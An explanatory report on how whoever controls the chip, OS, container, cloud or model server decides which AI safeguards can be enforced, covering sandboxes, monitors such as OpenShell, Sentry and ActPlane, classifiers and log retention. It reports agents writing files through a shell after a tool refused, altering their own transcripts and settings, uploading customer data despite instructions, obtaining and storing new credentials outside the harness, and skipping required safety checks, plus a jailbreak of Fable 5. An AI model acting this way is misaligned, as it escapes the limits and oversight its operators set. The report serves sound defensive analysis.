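# How control of the operating system, container or cloud limits which AI safeguards can be enforced

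## The layers beneath an AI system and why control of them matters

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour by an AI system or harmful use of it. Examples include a chatbot refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen, and the company that runs it closing the account of a customer who keeps asking. Nearly all safeguards depend on software running on a machine that somebody administers, and an administrator can normally read, change or stop anything on the machine, including the safeguards. A safeguard can therefore reliably restrain only people who do not control the machine it runs on.

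The deployment substrate is everything an AI system runs on: chips, operating system, containers, cloud platform and network. Security engineers have long been concerned with who controls it. AI agents have made that control important for AI safety too, because they edit files, run commands and call other companies' services, often on machines the model's developer does not own.

### From the chip to the tools

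Each layer of the substrate relies on the ones below it. From the bottom up, they are:

| Layer | What it does | What its administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Executes instructions, in a privileged mode or an ordinary one | Choose the software that the machine starts; cut the power |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual machines | Pause, copy, inspect or delete any virtual machine |
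| Operating system | Shares processor, memory, files and network among programs | Read any program's memory, replace programs, edit logs |
| Container | Gives a group of programs a restricted view of the operating system | Change the programs and files inside it |
| Model server | Loads the model and turns prompts into output | Choose the model, add filters, record the traffic |
| Harness | Turns the model into an agent by managing its loop, memory and tools | Edit the instructions and results that reach the model |
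| Tools | Carry out actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page | Decide what a call really does and what it returns |

The operating system provides most of the separation between programs. Its core, the kernel, runs in the chip's privileged mode and gives each program its own area of memory. To open a file, a program must ask the kernel through a system call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes system calls as the only legal crossing between a program and the kernel. On Linux, a container is a set of ordinary programs that share the host's kernel, which lets them see only part of the machine. A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it has its own kernel. The idea dates back to at least 1972, when *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the program that controls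 virtual machines as "an operating system for running an operating system".

On Unix-like systems, the account with unlimited rights is called root, and engineers use the word loosely for full administrative control at any layer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained why such control is so complete. Computers of the time confined each user's program to its own memory. The operating system needed all of memory to do its work, so it ran without that restriction, and anyone who got into the same privileged state could reach everything.

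Chips and kernels have become far more refined since then, but the principle still holds. A person with root on the host can read the memory of an agent's harness, replace the program, rewrite its log or delete the rule that kept it out of a directory, and nothing in the harness can prevent this. A person with root only inside a container controls that container's programs and files, but is still bound by the kernel's limits unless the kernel has a flaw or the owner misconfigured the container. Some recent chips encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor's administrator cannot read it, which means trusting the layer below, the chip and its maker, instead.

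### Two machines, two operators

The operator of a component is the person or firm with administrative control of the machine it runs on. An agent often has two operators, because the model runs in one place and the harness in another.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness runs on the user's computer. It assembles a prompt and sends it over the network to a server that runs the model. The server returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested tool call on the user's computer, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back, repeating this until it receives a final answer. OpenAI's server sets the system message, which is the instruction with the highest priority, while the user's side supplies the tool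 definitions and the other instructions. The server's address is a setting, so the user can connect the harness to a different server.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is arranged the same way. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program runs locally and sends prompts over the network, and customers can use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Sessions in the web version instead run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages.

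The split exists because a model on its own can only propose a command, and something else has to run it. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a developer who brings custom tools needs their own harness to run them, while OpenAI can run the loop itself for hosted tools.

The parts of an AI system can also run on separate infrastructure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept the harness, the log and the agent's workspace in a single container. Code written by the model ran alongside the credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input could steal the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and the credentials out of the code's reach. The workspace can now run on other infrastructure, such as a customer's private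 cloud.

Neither the model provider nor the user controls the other's machine. The provider receives the prompts, including the tool output that the harness appends, and can refuse to answer the next one, but it cannot restore a deleted folder on the user's computer. The user can rewrite the entire harness but cannot access a filter on the provider's server.

Deployments differ in who runs which part. In a managed model service, the provider or a cloud firm runs the model and customers send it requests. An agent host runs other people's agents or rents out servers to run them, and the model often comes from another firm. On a closed network, such as a military one, the model runs inside a customer's system that has no link to the public internet. Edge deployment puts the model on a phone, laptop, vehicle or local server. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run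 the model on suitable hardware.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for enforcement mechanisms since 1972. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, but the machines on sale could not keep a hostile programmer away from other people's data. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, drawing on work by the computer scientists Lampson, Graham and Denning. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements.

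- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. A program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system handled it, mostly with that check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

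*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to the defences of current agents. A rule in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one directory, fails every part of it. The model may not follow the rule, hostile text in the same input may override it, and nobody can verify its effect because that depends on a neural network. Checks outside the model can pass, but those now in use have gaps. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) in isolated containers. Gemini CLI's file tool rejected writes outside the permitted workspace, but its shell did not apply the same rule. In all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the write. Claude Code and Codex CLI, with permission checks bypassed, could also rewrite the transcripts of their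 own sessions, which makes those transcripts unreliable evidence for an investigation.

Steinder and Franke also argue that the platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request". NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* separates behavioural controls, which guide what an agent tries, from infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do. The harness is a behavioural control, partly because some harnesses build core parts as plugins that users can replace, and a layer designed to be modified cannot guarantee much against its own modification. NVIDIA develops a runtime that provides infrastructure controls, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

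The size requirement is the one least often met in practice. Li and colleagues give sandboxes on the host full marks for verifiability, but they grade only whether someone can check the policy in advance, which is less than Anderson required. A container relies on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, so it fails by the standard that GCOS III failed. A kernel can meet that standard if it is small enough. seL4, which is very small, has a mathematical proof of correctness, but cloud servers don't normally run it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that sits on the host and sees all of an agent's input and output, assumes that the monitor is small and tamper-proof. Enforcement against today's agents mostly relies on barriers that an agent probably cannot get past but that have seldom been proved sound.

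### Enforcement against the agent and against the operator

A mechanism is tamper-proof only against particular attackers. Anderson was concerned with a malicious user who has a legitimate account and writes hostile programs on a machine that the Air Force guards and runs. The design assumed physical security, reliable identification of users, protected communications and working hardware. It offered no defence against whoever ran the machine, which the Air Force did not need because it ran the machine itself.

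AI safeguards may have to hold against the AI system or against whoever runs it. Suppose a firm runs a coding agent in a container whose policy blocks access to a file of customers' passwords. The kernel rejects every attempt by the agent to open the file, whether through the file tool, the shell or a program the agent writes. But the firm's administrator can remove the block by editing one line of the policy and restarting the container. The policy therefore restricts the agent only for as long as the firm chooses to keep it.

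Even the first half of this holds only if the agent has less authority than its operator, and often it does not. Li and colleagues found that, by default, a coding agent acts with the full authority of the user who started it. With permission checks bypassed, all three agents could write to their own settings files, although the experiment did not establish that the programs then adopted the changes. Such changes could matter. For example, before Claude Code's web-fetching tool fetches a page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist, and one line in a settings file turns this check off. The option is there for the operator, but an agent that can write to the file may be able to use it too.

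A control can also restrict the operator without restricting the agent. A know-your-customer check, which verifies a customer's identity before giving access, may keep a sanctioned firm from renting a model, but it does not help when an honest customer's agent goes wrong. Other controls depend on a cooperative operator. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agents, and the gate's guarantee holds only if every action with outside effects waits for the gate to release it. A companion program searches the code for calls that bypass the gate. It catches some accidental bypasses by a well-meaning operator but would only briefly delay a hostile one.

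Contracts and laws can forbid an operator from lifting a rule and punish violations afterwards. External enforcement is narrower and means applying a limit through software or hardware that the restricted party cannot change or switch off. Someone else can impose such a limit on an operator only by controlling something the operator depends on, such as the model server, the cloud account or the chip.

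### Six kinds of safeguard

A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests. This disposition, called a trained refusal, is stored in the model's parameters rather than in a separate component, so it moves with them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measures of this sort, which change the AI system itself, from systems external to it. It compares the first to driver training and the second to traffic lights. The remaining safeguards are closer to the external systems.

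A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

Account suspension withdraws a customer's access to a model, and a provider can apply it to all customers at once. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from it and from the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and full access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic could do this because customers used the models as a service and held no copies.

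Limits on actions restrict which files an agent can open, which sites it can contact, how much it can spend and which credentials it can use. The harness, the container, the operating system or the network can apply them. Some limits work by withholding something from the agent. For example, an agent in Anthropic's hosted service can send code to a repository without handling the access token.

Logging records prompts, tool calls or network traffic for later review, and what it captures depends on where it runs. A model provider can record the conversation. Anthropic routes outbound traffic from Claude Code on the web through a proxy, which can record connections to other sites.

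Shutdown can mean stopping the agent, the model or the machine. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but an agent with two operators has no single place for the button. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the model provider cuts off access, a program the agent has already started on the user's computer keeps running. Perez wants a legal duty to maintain a means of stopping an agent at every site where someone could halt it.

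## How a runtime outside the agent limits what it can do

A runtime, the environment in which the harness and its tools execute, can block an agent's action regardless of how the model interpreted its prompt. One widely discussed example is OpenShell, open-source software that NVIDIA released in March 2026 and later made the core of its Open Agent Safety Platform.

Microsoft runs Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In one test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for viewing images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the text that came back. Its prompt included an instruction not to send data out, but nothing on the network blocked the upload. Nobody had attacked the agent. If the screenshot had come from a real customer, the customer's data would have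 ended up on an unvetted company's server.

### One upload, check by check

Suppose an agent inside OpenShell attempts the same upload. *Airlock* (2026), an academic paper on sandboxing rogue agents, describes the parts involved. Users interact only with a gateway, where they create agents and supply policies and credentials. For each agent, the gateway launches a supervisor, which allows or denies the agent's requests while it runs. The agent runs in a sandbox, under a small unprivileged program called the broker. The supervisor and the sandbox run in separate environments, such as two containers, so that code in the sandbox cannot edit the supervisor.

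To upload the screenshot, the agent must first read it from disk. Before the agent starts, OpenShell applies a list of permitted paths through Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts a program and everything it launches. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent can by default read system directories, write to its working directory and a temporary folder, and access nothing else unless the operator lists it. This keeps the agent from accessing the user's login keys, for example. The restrictions also apply equally to the shell and the file tool, unlike Gemini CLI's own workspace rule. But Landlock checks a file's location, not its contents. The screenshot is in the working directory because the agent needs it, so the agent can read it, along with any password that somebody left there. If OpenShell cannot apply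 part of the operator's list, by default it logs a serious warning and starts the agent anyway, though the operator can configure it not to start the agent.

Next, the agent has to open a network connection, which takes a system call. Another kernel feature, seccomp, filters system calls by type. OpenShell uses it to refuse calls that would let the agent read another program's memory, mount a file system or load code into the kernel, and no setting lets operators relax this. An upload needs none of those calls, but it does need network calls. The filter hands these to the broker, which forwards them to the supervisor. As a second barrier, OpenShell gives the sandbox no network at all in Docker, a common container system, and gives a virtual machine no network device, so the only way out is the channel to the supervisor. In Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, this barrier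 depends on a network plugin that the operator supplies, and NVIDIA advises operators to verify that it works.

The supervisor then compares the destination, the port and the program making the call with the policy, and refuses the request unless one entry matches all three. It also records a fingerprint of each authorised program at first use and refuses that program's requests if the file later changes. If the policy lists only the company's code repository and its model provider, the supervisor refuses the upload to the text-recognition site. OpenShell shows the refused request to the operator, who can approve it. The approved site then stays open to that sandbox for as long as the sandbox exists.

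This check works because the site is unknown. It would not stop the agent from posting the screenshot to a public page on a code-hosting site that it needs for its work. To catch that, the supervisor has to inspect the request itself. Its proxy can decrypt the traffic and compare the request's method and path with further rules, which might let the agent read from a repository but not write to it. Two defaults weaken this inspection. If a destination has no request rules, the proxy allows any method and any path. If the operator has written rules, OpenShell starts in "audit" mode, in which the proxy logs a violation but forwards the request anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in that mode, so that a mistaken rule does not break the agent's work, and enforcing the rules once the logs look right. If the operator forgets to turn on enforcement, requests that violate the rules will continue to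 go through.

The log entry can help investigate an incident but not prevent one, since the data may have gone by the time anyone reads it. For investigation, OpenShell has an advantage over a harness that keeps its own transcript, because its proxy runs outside the sandbox and the agent should not be able to rewrite what the proxy records. The log can still mislead, because it records a harmful request to a permitted site as permitted traffic.

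### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

Many requests need a login, and a stolen login is often more useful to an attacker than a stolen file. In another of Microsoft's incidents, an agent's short-lived access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, expired during a test. The harness was supposed to fetch credentials, but its source code was on a file system the agent could read. The agent worked out the login procedure from that code, got a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens to disk for later use, outside the harness's control.

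Like Anthropic, Microsoft moved the harness out of the agent's environment. It also adopted a rule that the sandbox may use credentials but never hold them. The agent's tools request a login as usual and receive a meaningless placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with a real credential as the request leaves. OpenShell also uses placeholders, and replaces a placeholder only for the hosts, ports and paths that the operator has authorised. Microsoft's limits are tighter. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so an agent that published its placeholder would give away nothing useful.

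Credential isolation doesn't cover secrets that appear in ordinary data. Microsoft's agent once found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings and saved it to long-term memory with a note never to use it. This left the password in two places that nobody would think to clean. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, but the filter can remove only secrets it recognises. Isolation also doesn't help when the agent uses valid access for a bad purpose, because the proxy will still supply the credential.

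### Sentry and the Open Agent Safety Platform

OpenShell's file and system-call rules rely on the host's kernel, so an agent's code could override them if it took over the host. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), presented on 28 September 2026, proposes a second set of checks on a different processor. OpenShell runs on the server's main processor, and a monitor named Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a data processing unit that handles the server's network traffic. NVIDIA was responding to reports from AI labs that agents had broken out of test environments and that some had misreported what they did.

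*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how Sentry uses the BlueField-4, hardware that sits on the machine's only path to the model. One component decrypts the agent's traffic and applies access rules to it. Another reads the host's memory directly, so Sentry can compare the running programs with an approved list without relying on what the host reports. Specialised AI models classify the agent's messages to detect changes in its behaviour. When Sentry finds a violation, the hardware can cut the agent off within milliseconds, and it keeps records designed to reveal tampering.

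These claims come from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware. The basic reasoning is sound, since changing software on the host does not change software on a separate processor. But the milliseconds measure how fast the hardware acts after Sentry has found a violation. It matters more how often the classifiers miss a violation or cut off an agent that was doing its job, and outside tests do not yet seem to have measured this. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reported that NVIDIA also claims the platform could have prevented a hack of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. That claim is hard to assess because the outcome would have depended on the policy someone had written beforehand.

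*NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform. Sentry is an optional part of it, so that figure gives little indication of how many agents are monitored by a separate processor.

Independent tests of OpenShell are scarce too. ConstantX's *Decision Coverage Report* (2026), from a little-known publisher, examined the launch-week version inside NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package of OpenShell with the OpenClaw agent. ConstantX ran 19 hostile scenarios six times each and reported that the system contained all 114 attempts. But the operating system blocked the action in only 33 runs. The model refused in 60, and ConstantX could not tell what had happened in the other 21. Of the 18 attempts to leak data over the network, the model refused 16 and the other two were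 unclear, so the test barely tested the network controls. In one scenario the agent read a file of dummy credentials and printed a summary of them but declined to send them out, which a more compliant model might have tried to do.

ConstantX also found no log entry for any blocked action. NVIDIA's current documentation describes logs of denied requests, so this may have been fixed. Each of ConstantX's scenarios was a single prompt, so the tests did not cover the persistent, many-step behaviour that worried the labs. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) judges OpenShell's features broader and better tested than those of its own sandbox, but leaves a systematic comparison for later.

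### ActPlane: rules that span several actions

An allowlist of files and sites covers only some of what people want from an agent. To measure how much, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files that software projects give coding agents. They split the files from 64 popular projects into 2,116 statements, of which 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on an action.

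| What someone must check to apply the policy | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or style only | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring a variable |
| A single action | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several actions, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

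Zheng and colleagues built a policy engine, ActPlane, for the 607 policies in the last two rows. Its rules run inside the Linux kernel, where they apply to scripts the agent wrote earlier as well as to direct commands. To enforce rules that span several actions, ActPlane labels programs, files and network connections, and passes the labels along as data moves. A program that reads a file of secrets acquires the file's label, and so does anything the program writes. A rule can then bar every program with that label from the network. In the upload example, the operator could label the screenshots confidential and still let the agent use the internet for everything else.

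Unusually, agents write many of the rules in this design, because 73.6% of the policies with some observable effect do not name the commands or files they concern. "The full test suite", for example, means a different command in each project, and the agent has already read the project. Rules that an agent writes for itself give little protection if the agent turns hostile, and Zheng and colleagues promise only that they help a cooperative agent comply. The security guarantee covers rules that a privileged program loads before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions to those rules but cannot loosen them.

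ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 recorded coding sessions it was tested on. Three methods that check only tool calls did so in 45% to 49%, and caught almost nothing when the forbidden step was hidden inside another program. Much of ActPlane's lead came from its error messages. Without an explanation of which rule the agent had broken, the kernel detected nearly as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 31% of the detected cases, down from 98%. ActPlane slowed a set of typical agent actions by 1.9%, and a much heavier software build by up to 8.4%.

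The safety test used 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that instructs an agent to do office or personal work involving an unsafe act, such as leaking credentials or falsifying financial records. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, or 74%. The remaining 26% were 28 tasks of three kinds:

- The harm lay in a chat message, which left no trace that the operating system could check.
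- The agent wrote harmful content into a file.
- The harm happened inside another service, for example as a change to a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule, but the agent got the same result by a route ActPlane did not monitor.

ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, which would annoy users in daily work.

The 74% probably overstates what to expect in practice. For each task, a separate agent wrote the rules in advance from the task description, which in this benchmark often revealed the harmful act. Microsoft's agent, by contrast, received an innocent request and went wrong halfway through. Nobody reading that request would have thought to write a rule about text-recognition websites, although a general rule against unknown sites would have worked.

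### What 70 agent projects can show about isolation

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) compared the designs of 70 publicly available agent projects. About 31% ran tools in containers, 45% used separate processes on the same system, 7% used another kind of sandbox and 17% had no isolation. Every project with container isolation also had a policy engine, software that applies explicit rules to the agent's actions. Of the projects without container isolation, 23% had one.

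The study recorded which features the projects had and did not measure how often their agents caused harm, so it cannot show that containers make agents safer. A policy engine may restrict nothing, because it contains a rule that permits everything or runs in a mode that only logs. The link between containers and policy engines may not be causal either. A company that sells to banks will probably add both because its customers demand them. Large projects also tend to have more features overall, averaging 6.2 of the design features Wei counted, compared with 2.3 for small projects. Wei calls the results descriptive and makes no causal claim.

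One of the supporting numbers is also wrong, or at least mislabelled. Wei reports a "support" of 0.89 for this pairing and defines support as the fraction of projects with both features. If only 31% of projects use containers, at most 31% can have both containers and a policy engine. Counting every form of isolation raises that limit only to 83%. The error may not affect the comparison of 100% with 23%, but outsiders cannot easily check because Wei keeps the coded dataset internal.

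A better test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without isolation and count the harmful results, as Zheng and colleagues did for ActPlane's rules. The more useful finding in Wei's study may be that 40% of the projects kept no record of security events and only 5% kept one designed to reveal tampering. In many of these projects, an operator would struggle to reconstruct what an agent had done.

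### The semantic gap

A kernel handles an upload as a series of operations: opening a file, connecting to an address and sending bytes. It can check whether a rule permits each operation, but not whether the bytes are a bug report or a patient's medical history. Security engineers call this distance between an operation and its meaning the semantic gap. ActPlane's labels narrow the gap by tracking where data came from, but they don't capture what a message means or whether sending it is a good idea.

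Trend Micro applied the point to OpenShell in a March 2026 article. Agents often reach tools and other agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for such requests. If the policy lets an agent contact a billing service over MCP, OpenShell forwards the agent's messages without checking whether they are legitimate. An instruction to pay a forged invoice would go through, and the log would show approved traffic. Trend Micro sells security products and has a reason to stress what a rival's product lacks, but NVIDIA concedes much the same. Its list of common weaknesses in agent systems includes permitted services that can move data, and it accepts that a policy can be wrong.

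The gap also affects actions that leak nothing. Microsoft had instructed its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent decided that the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down, so no file rule, proxy or credential check would have stopped it. A command that is routine on a test machine can be disastrous on one that customers rely on.

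For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. This is safe, but a person has to approve trivial changes as well as dangerous ones. The company is building a guard, separate from the agent, that would score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is, and let low-risk actions proceed without approval. The guard could separate some trivial changes from dangerous ones, but its scores, like the outputs of Sentry's classifiers, are estimates and will sometimes be wrong. Much of the appeal of a runtime is that it applies a fixed rule the same way every time, and a system that has to judge meaning loses some of that consistency.

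### The operator can change the policy

None of these checks binds the operator, who writes the policy. In OpenShell, the operator can replace the network rules of a running sandbox with one command. The file and process rules are fixed once a sandbox exists, but the operator can destroy the sandbox and create another with looser rules. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2026) also describes OpenShell's policy prover, which checks mathematically that a policy stays within limits set by the organisation. These limits can restrain a careless team inside a company, but the company itself can loosen them.

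*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that an insider could deliberately disable the sandbox or the logs. Sentry makes tampering harder for an agent that has taken over the host, but the firm that buys the hardware chooses whether to install Sentry and which rules to give it. Because OpenShell is open source and optional, an operator who wants an agent without limits can avoid these checks by starting the agent somewhere else.

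## Managed model services, where the provider runs the model

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most capable models only as services, so an agent that uses one must send each request to a server that somebody else runs, even if the operator has removed every rule from the agent's runtime. Whoever runs that server can check, record or refuse the request, or answer it with a different model, and the operator cannot switch off any of these controls.

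### Checks on each request

Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a useful example because Anthropic documents their safeguards in some detail. Anthropic first checks who is asking. Anyone with an account can use Fable, but the Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards, are reserved for approved partners. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme for easier access to the less capable Opus models.

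Classifiers then check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they look for offensive hacking techniques, biology that could be used to make weapons as well as medicines, some work on building advanced AI, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

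A provider that runs the model can also make checks that nobody else can. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads the model's internal activations on every request. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Customers receive only the answer, so they could not build such a probe or disable it.

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice when a blocked request goes to a weaker model. Opus 4.8 takes the hacking requests, and Opus 5 takes those on biology and AI development. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reporting on the original release, said the weaker model is used because it lacks the ability to complete the dangerous requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic put this rerouting at under 5% of sessions at launch. Developers who connect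 their own software to Fable have to configure the rerouting themselves, and until they do, a blocked request ends in a refusal.

As a safeguard, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, so that probing a classifier with thousands of attempts costs money.

The provider can change all this without the customer installing anything. On 6 August 2026, for example, Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platforms. The versions sold through other companies' clouds were to follow.

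A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time will miss some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage campaigns may also look harmless until someone compares many requests. For these reasons, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models since June 2026. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

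Anthropic enforces the storage rule technically as well as by contract. Its servers reject requests to Fable 5 from organisations that have storage turned off, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

### The same model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud they already use, because this spares them a new supplier and contract. The customer's experience is much the same in each cloud, but the company that operates the safeguards varies. The table shows who operates them for the Fable models in late 2026.

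| Where the customer buys | Who runs the classifiers | Who keeps the logs | Who can suspend a customer | What zero data retention removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly, or an "Anthropic managed" version on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic, for 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Anthropic | Stored prompts and outputs, except flagged ones |
| Amazon Bedrock | Blocking classifiers come with the model, apparently inside Amazon's cloud; Amazon runs later abuse detection | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Amazon | Amazon's stored copies, and with them the later detection and human review |
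| Google Cloud, "Google managed" version | Google and Anthropic | Google, for up to 30 days; the companies' documents conflict on whether Anthropic receives the data | Google | Google's special logging terms, for projects that win approval |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, for 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Anthropic, and presumably Microsoft through the Azure account | Stored prompts and outputs, except flagged ones |

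Microsoft mostly just sells access to Claude models in Foundry. Customers sign in and pay through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. Some Claude models run on Azure's hardware under Anthropic's control, while the Fable models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, along with the filters and the abuse review. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted European customers who found OpenAI's models easier to get approved for this reason, and a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry.

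Amazon's arrangement has changed since June. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic. With earlier models, that data had stayed inside AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS was no longer a neutral broker. AWS has since ended the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores the data and does any human review itself, because the model's maker requires review as a condition of access. Anthropic therefore has to trust AWS to do the review well.

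The blocking classifiers still apply on Bedrock, where AWS returns a refusal and a reason. AWS does not say who operates them, but they probably run inside AWS, because they need to read the prompt and AWS states that prompts do not go to Anthropic.

The published documents on Google's version conflict. Google Cloud tells customers that to use Fable 5 they must enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic states on its website that the stored data stays in Google's cloud. One of these may be out of date, as Amazon's customers faced a similar requirement in June. A May 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also let Google keep the data for 60 days, compared with 30 in Google's current documentation.

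Dividing the logs this way protects customers' privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. If an attacker uses one account at Anthropic and another on Bedrock, each company has only part of the evidence, and they must compare it to see the whole pattern.

### What zero data retention removes

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after it responds. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they hold confidential information.

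Under such a contract, classifiers still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years. It does not keep traffic that no classifier flagged at the time. Most of that traffic is innocent, but it also contains the evidence that would expose an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

Anthropic therefore excluded its most capable models from these contracts, and many customers objected. Microsoft, which resells Fable 5, was among them, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Anthropic then worked out a compromise with more than 100 customers, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated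 systems scan the logs for misuse and send any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The phased rollout began in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic, The Stack reported.

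Customer-held logs should work well when the customer wants to stop misuse. A bank, for example, wants to know if somebody has stolen its login or if one of its agents has started attacking other systems. The logs work much less well against a customer who misuses the model deliberately, because a firm that uses it to break into competitors' systems would receive the warning about itself and hold the evidence. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored a warning. Offering the scheme only to eligible customers lowers the risk of deliberate misuse, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers.

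Google makes a similar allowance for customers with a negotiated master agreement, exempting them by default from human review when they use Google's own models. In practice, this reduces scrutiny of the customers with the most bargaining power.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic used nearly all of these controls on Fable 5 within a month of releasing it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June, were the same underlying model, and the classifiers were much of what made Fable safe to sell to the public. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only harmless material. Honest programmers would run into more refusals as a result.

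Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the boundary. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. The order to bar foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

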